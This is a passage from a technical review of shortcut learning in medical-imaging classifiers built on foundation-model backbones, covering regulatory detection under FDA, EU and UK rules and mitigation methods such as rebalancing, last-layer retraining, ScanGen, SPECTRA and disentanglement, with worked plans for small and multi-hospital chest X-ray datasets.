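If the company reports only the overall specificity, 80% may be close enough to the predicate's for clearance. Results by hospital, which the FDA recommends, would show a difference at the third one, but with 100 moles per hospital, the company could plausibly attribute it to harder cases. Comparing results for inked and unmarked moles would make the problem obvious, but the company has to think of ink first. If all three hospitals had photographed their moles before marking them, none of these comparisons would reveal the problem, and the company would have to add ink marks to test for it.

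The next table shows where each set of rules could bring the two problems to light.

| Rules | Force | Where the ink shortcut could emerge | What happens to the undocumented backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US substantial equivalence | Binding | Performance testing, if enough test images contain ink | No general duty to name the pretraining data |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Recommendation, not final | Results by site or confounder; robustness tests | The company cannot supply the recommended details, so a reviewer may ask why |
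| FDA paper on generative AI | No policy | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Hazard analysis, because the ink problem is known | May come up in the description of the software's development |
| EU AI Act | Binding for devices from August 2028, unless the law changes | Examination of the clinical data for bias; robustness | The company cannot complete the required documentation |
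| UK device regulations | Binding | Risk analysis | No specific duty |
| Good machine learning practice | Voluntary | Tests that consider confounders | No specific recommendation |

The missing record would cause the most difficulty under the AI Act. Because the backbone was public, the company probably could not require its supplier to provide the missing information, and might have to rebuild the product on a documented network. But under a transitional rule, products already on sale when the Act's duties begin come under those duties only if their design later changes significantly. A company that launched this classifier in 2027 and kept its design largely unchanged might never have to identify the backbone.

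Identifying the backbone wouldn't necessarily expose the ink shortcut either. If the engineer found an old email and the company could report that it used ImageNet weights, the reviewer would know as much about this network as most researchers know about the networks in this field, but still wouldn't know whether the product reacts to ink.

### The case for testing only the finished device

This example supports the FDA's preference for device-level evidence. A paired ink test on the finished product measures the error that could harm patients, whether it came from pretraining or from the clinical images. A test of the backbone alone could overstate the problem, because a backbone may respond strongly to an artefact that the finished model hardly uses, as happened with hospital signatures in the pathology models when the training data was balanced. Even a backbone that passes every test can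 become part of a faulty product if the model learns a shortcut from the clinical data.

A component test is also difficult to define because a backbone's developer cannot foresee every use, and the same feature may be a shortcut in one product and useful in another. A pneumothorax detector should not respond to metal tubes, for example, but software that checks tube placement must. Requiring tests of every backbone could also discourage developers from releasing good models for medical use, with little benefit if the finished devices need the same tests anyway.

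The argument depends on the device tests including the right artefacts, and current rules mostly leave that choice to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that knows its backbone was trained on watermarked photographs has a reason to add watermarks to its test images. Good records of which backbone each product uses would also let regulators find every product that contains a faulty one and ask for the relevant device test. For these purposes, the manufacturer needs to know what the backbone is and which artefacts it responds to, but the backbone does not need separate approval.

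## What should change when a foundation model is fine-tuned for clinical use?

The most useful change is to remove the correlation between artefacts and diagnoses in the clinical training data. In tests on medical images, rebalancing the data repaired most of the damage from a known shortcut, and more complex training methods usually added little. Developers should also compare backbones on test sets where that correlation is reversed, and check which artefacts a backbone responds to before deciding whether to freeze it.

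### Choosing a backbone

Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between models when all the candidates are good. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), frozen models for sorting blood cells scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on familiar images, too close together to rank them. The pathology models CONCH and Hibou-L both told tumour from normal tissue with 97.1% accuracy. Grisi and colleagues found that tissue type mattered more than hospital in CONCH's features (median margin 0.20, level with the best of their 20 models), while hospital mattered far more in Hibou-L's (−0.44, the lowest of the 20).

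A developer can use a reversed-correlation test to compare frozen backbones on the intended task. Suppose one backbone has an AUC of 0.90 on ordinary images and 0.60 on the reversed test, and another has 0.88 and 0.80. The second is usually the better choice, because its AUC is 0.02 lower in familiar conditions but 0.20 higher when conditions change. A developer who plans to fine-tune the whole network needs to test the best candidates again afterwards.

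Test images should come from scanners that are not represented in the backbone's training data. The blood-cell study fine-tuned a general DINOv2 model on labelled images from one scanner, then trained a new final layer on a separate collection. The F1 score rose from 0.50 to 0.78 on the scanner used for fine-tuning, but only from 0.61 to 0.76 on another. Part of the apparent robustness came from fine-tuning on images from the same scanner. Something similar may have helped Midnight-12k, which ranked first on two of Grisi and colleagues' benchmarks and seventh on the third. It was trained only on TCGA, a public collection that supplied the images for one of the two benchmarks where it ranked first.

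All of this evidence comes from clinical images. A better backbone cannot make up for poor data. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison across four chest X-ray collections in which no architecture was consistently robust and the datasets mattered more than the network design.

### Freezing or fine-tuning

A frozen backbone keeps any unwanted response to an artefact that it learned in pretraining, while full fine-tuning can add a new shortcut. Which risk is greater depends on whether the backbone responds to the artefact before clinical training and on how the artefact is distributed in the clinical data.

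| Artefact in the clinical data | Backbone responds strongly | Backbone responds weakly |
|---|---|---|
| More common in one class | Fix the data first, because neither choice is safe | Freeze, so the network cannot build a detector for it |
| Equally common in both classes | Fine-tune the whole network | Choose by accuracy at new hospitals |
| Absent | Add it at random to both classes, then fine-tune the whole network | Choose by accuracy at new hospitals |

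The advice to fine-tune comes from studies of photographs, mainly Salman and colleagues' experiments with yellow squares, while the advice to freeze comes from Jabbour and colleagues' work on chest X-rays. Nobody has tested everything in the table on a single clinical dataset.

The amount of labeled data also matters. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a CT model whose balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each class) was 0.804 after full fine-tuning and 0.779 with frozen features. As labels became scarce, full fine-tuning lost more performance than frozen features did, and with 20% of the labels or fewer it no longer significantly beat the baseline models. For the pathology model UNI, the two approaches did about equally well on local data, but frozen features did better on an outside collection.

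*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) also provides evidence for keeping features frozen. Fine-tuning all or part of anatomix, a medical model, gave worse results on every dataset than a new method built on its frozen features. But that method included its own training procedure, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

Developers can also freeze only some layers. Since probes detected noise shortcuts in early layers and square shortcuts in later ones, freezing the early layers might stop a network from learning to use noise but do little to stop it from learning to use drains or tags. This is untested, and it would not help if the early layers already responded to noise.

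### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train the whole network on all the data, including the false link between the label and an irrelevant cue. They then replace the final layer with one fitted to a small held-out set in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. The method assumes that the network has learned good features for the real task but gives them too little weight.

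Their main test used pictures of land and water birds, and 95% of the training pictures had the matching background. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Even a network trained without any mismatched pictures recognised about 94% of the birds in its worst group on a plain grey background, compared with 38.4% on the original backgrounds, so it had learned what the birds looked like but mostly used the background.

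The method can fail when the cue predicts the label perfectly and is much easier to learn than the real signal. Kirichenko and colleagues found this with images that paired a simple handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. A chest drain is likewise much easier to learn than a thin rim of air, so developers should not assume that a network has learned good features for the disease. Useful features can also disappear before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) improved worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks by retraining on features from every layer.

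The clinical evidence is less encouraging. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on the public skin images in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. They pasted patches onto images of malignant lesions to supply the missing combination for retraining and testing.

| Test images | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after |
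|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

After retraining, the network found many more cancers in images without patches, but it also raised many more false alarms. Its average accuracy on benign and malignant images without patches rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The original training set had over seven times as many benign images as malignant ones, while the retraining set had equal numbers. Much of the change may therefore reflect a greater tendency to classify any lesion as malignant.

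The last row suggests another problem. Before retraining, the model was about equally accurate on malignant images with and without patches. Afterwards, it was much more accurate on those with patches, perhaps because the new layer had learned that pasted patches, unlike real ones, always meant cancer. Le and colleagues also found features that responded to both lesions and patches, and a new final layer cannot separate the two signals within such a feature. Last-layer retraining takes little compute, so it is worth trying, but its best results come from photographs and text.

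### Composing the clinical data

Balancing the training data has stronger clinical support. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert, with the patient's sex matching the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The AUC was 0.46 on a test set where this correlation was reversed. Balancing the data by repeating images from the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis raised it to 0.84. The AUC on the ordinary test set also rose, from 0.79 to 0.88.

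Rebalancing the training data can counter two false cues at once. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) linked age group in a brain MRI training set to both sex and the study that supplied the scan. Rebalancing the set by repeating images raised accuracy from 43% to 82% on a test with those links reversed. In a similar test on chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 43% to 70%. The repeated images more than tripled the size of the MRI training set, which slowed training without adding new patients.

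These results agree with Wang and Russakovsky's work on photographs. However, Müller and Berens started from random weights, so their experiment shows that balancing works against locally learned shortcuts, but not how well it corrects a response inherited from a foundation model.

Removing a visible artefact, for example by covering corner text, also breaks the false link. But other cues may remain, as they did in the cropped COVID-19 X-rays, and the model can still respond to the artefact as it learned to in pretraining. Developers can instead add the artefact to a random half of the images in each class, though the evidence for this so far comes only from photographs. They should add it in the same way to both classes, or the editing itself can become a cue, as may have happened with the pasted patches.

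### Training on matched scans

A laboratory can scan the same tissue on several machines, which lets a network learn directly which differences to ignore. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, did this with a method called ScanGen. Their task was to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene from slides of lung cancer. They kept the pathology backbone frozen and placed a small trainable network between it and the classifier. To the usual loss, they added

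(1 − α) · d(same tissue, different scanners)² + α · max(0, r − d(different tissue, same scanner))²

where d is the distance between two sets of features, α balances the two terms and r is a target distance. The first term pulls together scans of the same tissue. The second pushes apart different tissues from the same scanner until they are at least r apart. Without it, the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every slide the same features.

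Suppose α = 0.2 and r = 1, two scans of the same specimen are 0.4 apart, and scans of two specimens from the same scanner are 0.3 apart. The added loss is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.226. If training changes these distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the added loss falls to 0.016.

The method requires specimen and scanner labels for each image, as well as the usual diagnostic labels. Carloni and colleagues used 1,144 public slides to train the model to detect the mutation, and 54 specimens, each scanned on six machines, to train it to ignore differences between scanners. On 224 other specimens, the variation in predictions between scanners fell by 8% to 69% across five backbones. The AUC for the mutation rose by 0.011 to 0.034 for all five. Training on three types of scanner reduced the variation by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. Pairs of similar scanners helped least. The team did not run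 a reversed-correlation test, and a model can give the same answer on every scanner while relying on another shortcut.

ScanGen leaves the backbone unchanged, so each new task needs its own training. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, changes the backbone by adding small modules with less than 5% as many weights, and it needs no diagnostic labels. Its training images show 46 types of tissue under combinations of stain and scanner. The network is given one patch and must find the matching location among 900 patches from a different combination. Because all 900 share the same stain and scanner, recognising the scanner doesn't help it find the match.

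SPECTRA raised the PathoROB robustness index of all seven models tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. These gains are somewhat inflated because the team used the same index to decide when to stop training. A fairer measure is the average AUC on 38 separate classification tasks, which rose by 0.009 to 0.038.

But calibration got worse for four of the seven models. On a set of images from TCGA, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. Each hospital code in TCGA corresponds to a single type of cancer, so some of this loss could come from a model no longer recognising the hospital. The model could also have lost useful information about the tissue, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

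*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) also reports gains in robustness and performance without using labels. But as of September 2026 it had no methods section, according to the SPECTRA paper, so other developers could not reproduce the procedure.

This approach suits pathology better than radiology. A laboratory can rescan a slide as often as it likes, but a hospital can't expose patients to extra X-rays just to produce matched images.

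### Comparing images of the same patient

Many patients do, however, have X-rays from before and after a procedure. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to train a small network on top of a frozen BiomedCLIP backbone. The loss pulls together images with the same diagnosis and pushes apart images with different ones. The pull has a weight of 4 for two images of the same patient when only one shows the artefact, 2 when both or neither show it, and 1 for images of different patients.

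The method needs patient identifiers, and an expert must label ten images for each combination of diagnosis and artefact, or 40 in all. It labels the remaining images by their similarity to these examples. The estimated labels had an AUC of 0.973 for medical devices in CheXpert and 0.809 for rulers in the ISIC 2020 skin images.

| Method | CheXpert, worst group | CheXpert, average | ISIC, worst group | ISIC, average |
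|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary final layer | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Final layer with rare groups weighted more | 71.0% | 80.0% | 58.6% | 74.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 58.6% | 69.3% | 26.9% | 61.2% |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 80.7% | 65.0% | 80.3% |

On CheXpert, simple weighting achieved almost all of the improvement. The rarity of melanoma probably explains most of the 0% on ISIC, rather than extreme reliance on rulers, because 98.2% of the test images were benign and a model that called every lesion benign would have the same two scores. SpurCon's AUC on ISIC was 0.848, slightly lower than the ordinary final layer's 0.863. The comparison with last-layer retraining is also uneven, because Nadir and colleagues ran that method on an ImageNet backbone.

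### Separating the disease from the artefact

Feature disentanglement divides a network's features into one part for the disease, z₁, and one for the artefact, z₂. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and λ sets the size of the penalty. One choice for D is distance correlation. It is high when images that are close together in z₁ also tend to be close in z₂, and zero only when the parts are independent. Another choice is mutual information, which a second network has to estimate. Either way, every training image needs a label for the artefact.

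Müller and Berens compared these methods with rebalancing on CheXpert and on retinal scans. In the retinal scans, they linked drusen (deposits under the retina) to a filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail.

| Method | Reversed AUC, fluid around the lungs (sex) | Reversed AUC, drusen (filter) | Training time on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
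| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 minutes |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 minutes |

Distance correlation hardly helped with the sex shortcut unless the team also rebalanced the data. Adding it to rebalancing made little difference to the sex shortcut but more to the filter shortcut, although the filter result for rebalancing varied considerably between runs. The combination did make the disease features less informative about sex, as a simple classifier identified sex from them 54% of the time, compared with 67% after rebalancing alone. Neither approach reduced the AUC on ordinary test images.

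MIMM-X extends the mutual information method to several artefacts. On the reversed MRI test, Fay and colleagues found that it reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for rebalancing. But rebalancing did better when the test data had no false link, with 87.3% compared with 82.6%. The gains on reversed tests are too small to justify starting with a disentanglement method, though one may be worth adding if balancing leaves a clear gap.

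### When the artefact is unknown

Most of these methods require someone to name the artefact. If nobody can, developers can still balance diagnoses across the hospital, scanner, ward and date recorded with each image. This should weaken any unknown cue that varies with those factors.

Another option is to search the model's features for shortcuts. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes a detector that learns to find shortcuts from a varied set of images, and a way to retrain the model to rely on them less. Fel and colleagues found drains and printed text in RAD-DINO's features, and they add a penalty for using the features they find. For a final layer with weights w, the simplest version adds λ(w · v)² to the loss, where v is the direction in which the features change when the artefact appears. If w · v is zero, moving the features along v doesn't change the score. Penalising eight directions worked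 better than penalising one, perhaps because drains vary in side and position.

This search still relied on some knowledge of the artefact, because the team found the directions using 600 X-rays chosen so that half of the patients in each class had drains. A hospital that did not know about the artefact could not choose such a set. The possibility of an unknown shortcut is therefore a reason for more testing before use, even after a search like this.

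### A plan for a small hospital dataset

Suppose a hospital has 600 chest X-rays from 600 patients and wants to detect pneumothorax.

| | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 150 | 50 |
| No pneumothorax | 20 | 380 |

A model that detected only drains would have an AUC of 0.85. The hospital should first search its archive for more patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, such as those whose lung has re-expanded. If it finds 80, it can set aside 20 patients from each of the four groups for testing and train on the other 600.

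With so few images, the hospital should freeze the backbone and compare several candidates on the reversed-correlation test. It should then train the final layer with equal total weight on each group. Each of the 30 remaining untreated pneumothorax cases would count 12 times as much as each of the 360 patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. A few unusual cases among those 30 could therefore distort the model, which is another reason to train only the final layer. SpurCon would have no before-and-after pairs to train on, because each patient has only one X-ray.

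The test can reveal only large failures, because one patient changes a group's accuracy by five percentage points. The hospital should also add text tags to copies of all 80 test images and see whether the scores change.

### A plan for a large multi-hospital dataset

Suppose two hospitals supply 30,000 training X-rays each, with pneumothorax in 20% of the first hospital's images and 2% of the second's, and two other hospitals supply the test images. A model that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.73 on the training images.

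The developer can keep all 6,600 images with a pneumothorax and reduce the second hospital's other images from 29,400 to 2,400. This leaves 33,000 images and a pneumothorax rate of 20% at both hospitals, so recognising the hospital no longer helps predict a pneumothorax. The developer should then weight the images so that, within each hospital, drains are equally common in images with and without a pneumothorax.

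The developer now has enough data to fine-tune the whole network, preferably after training only the final layer. The developer can then retrain the final layer on a balanced, held-out set and keep the result only if it improves both performance on the reversed test and accuracy at the two new hospitals. If a gap remains between patients with and without drains, distance correlation is a reasonable addition. The developer also has to recalibrate the probabilities for each hospital, because the disease rate in the training data was ten times the second hospital's actual rate.

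| Decision | Small dataset | Large dataset | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Compare frozen candidates on a reversed test | Do the same, then retest the best after fine-tuning | Clinical images |
| Layers to train | Final layer only | Final layer, then the whole network | Clinical images for freezing; photographs for the two-step order |
| Balancing | Find rare cases and weight the groups | Discard surplus images, then weight by drain | Clinical images |
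| Text tags that the backbone responds to | Choose another backbone | Add tags at random to both classes and fine-tune | Photographs |
| Last-layer retraining | Already part of the plan | Try it on held-out balanced data | Mostly photographs, with mixed clinical results |
| Disentanglement | Leave out | Add distance correlation if a gap remains | Clinical images, without a pretrained backbone |

The small hospital's plan fails if every candidate backbone confuses drains with disease. The hospital has too few untreated cases to correct the backbone safely, so it should pool its data with other hospitals before building a model.
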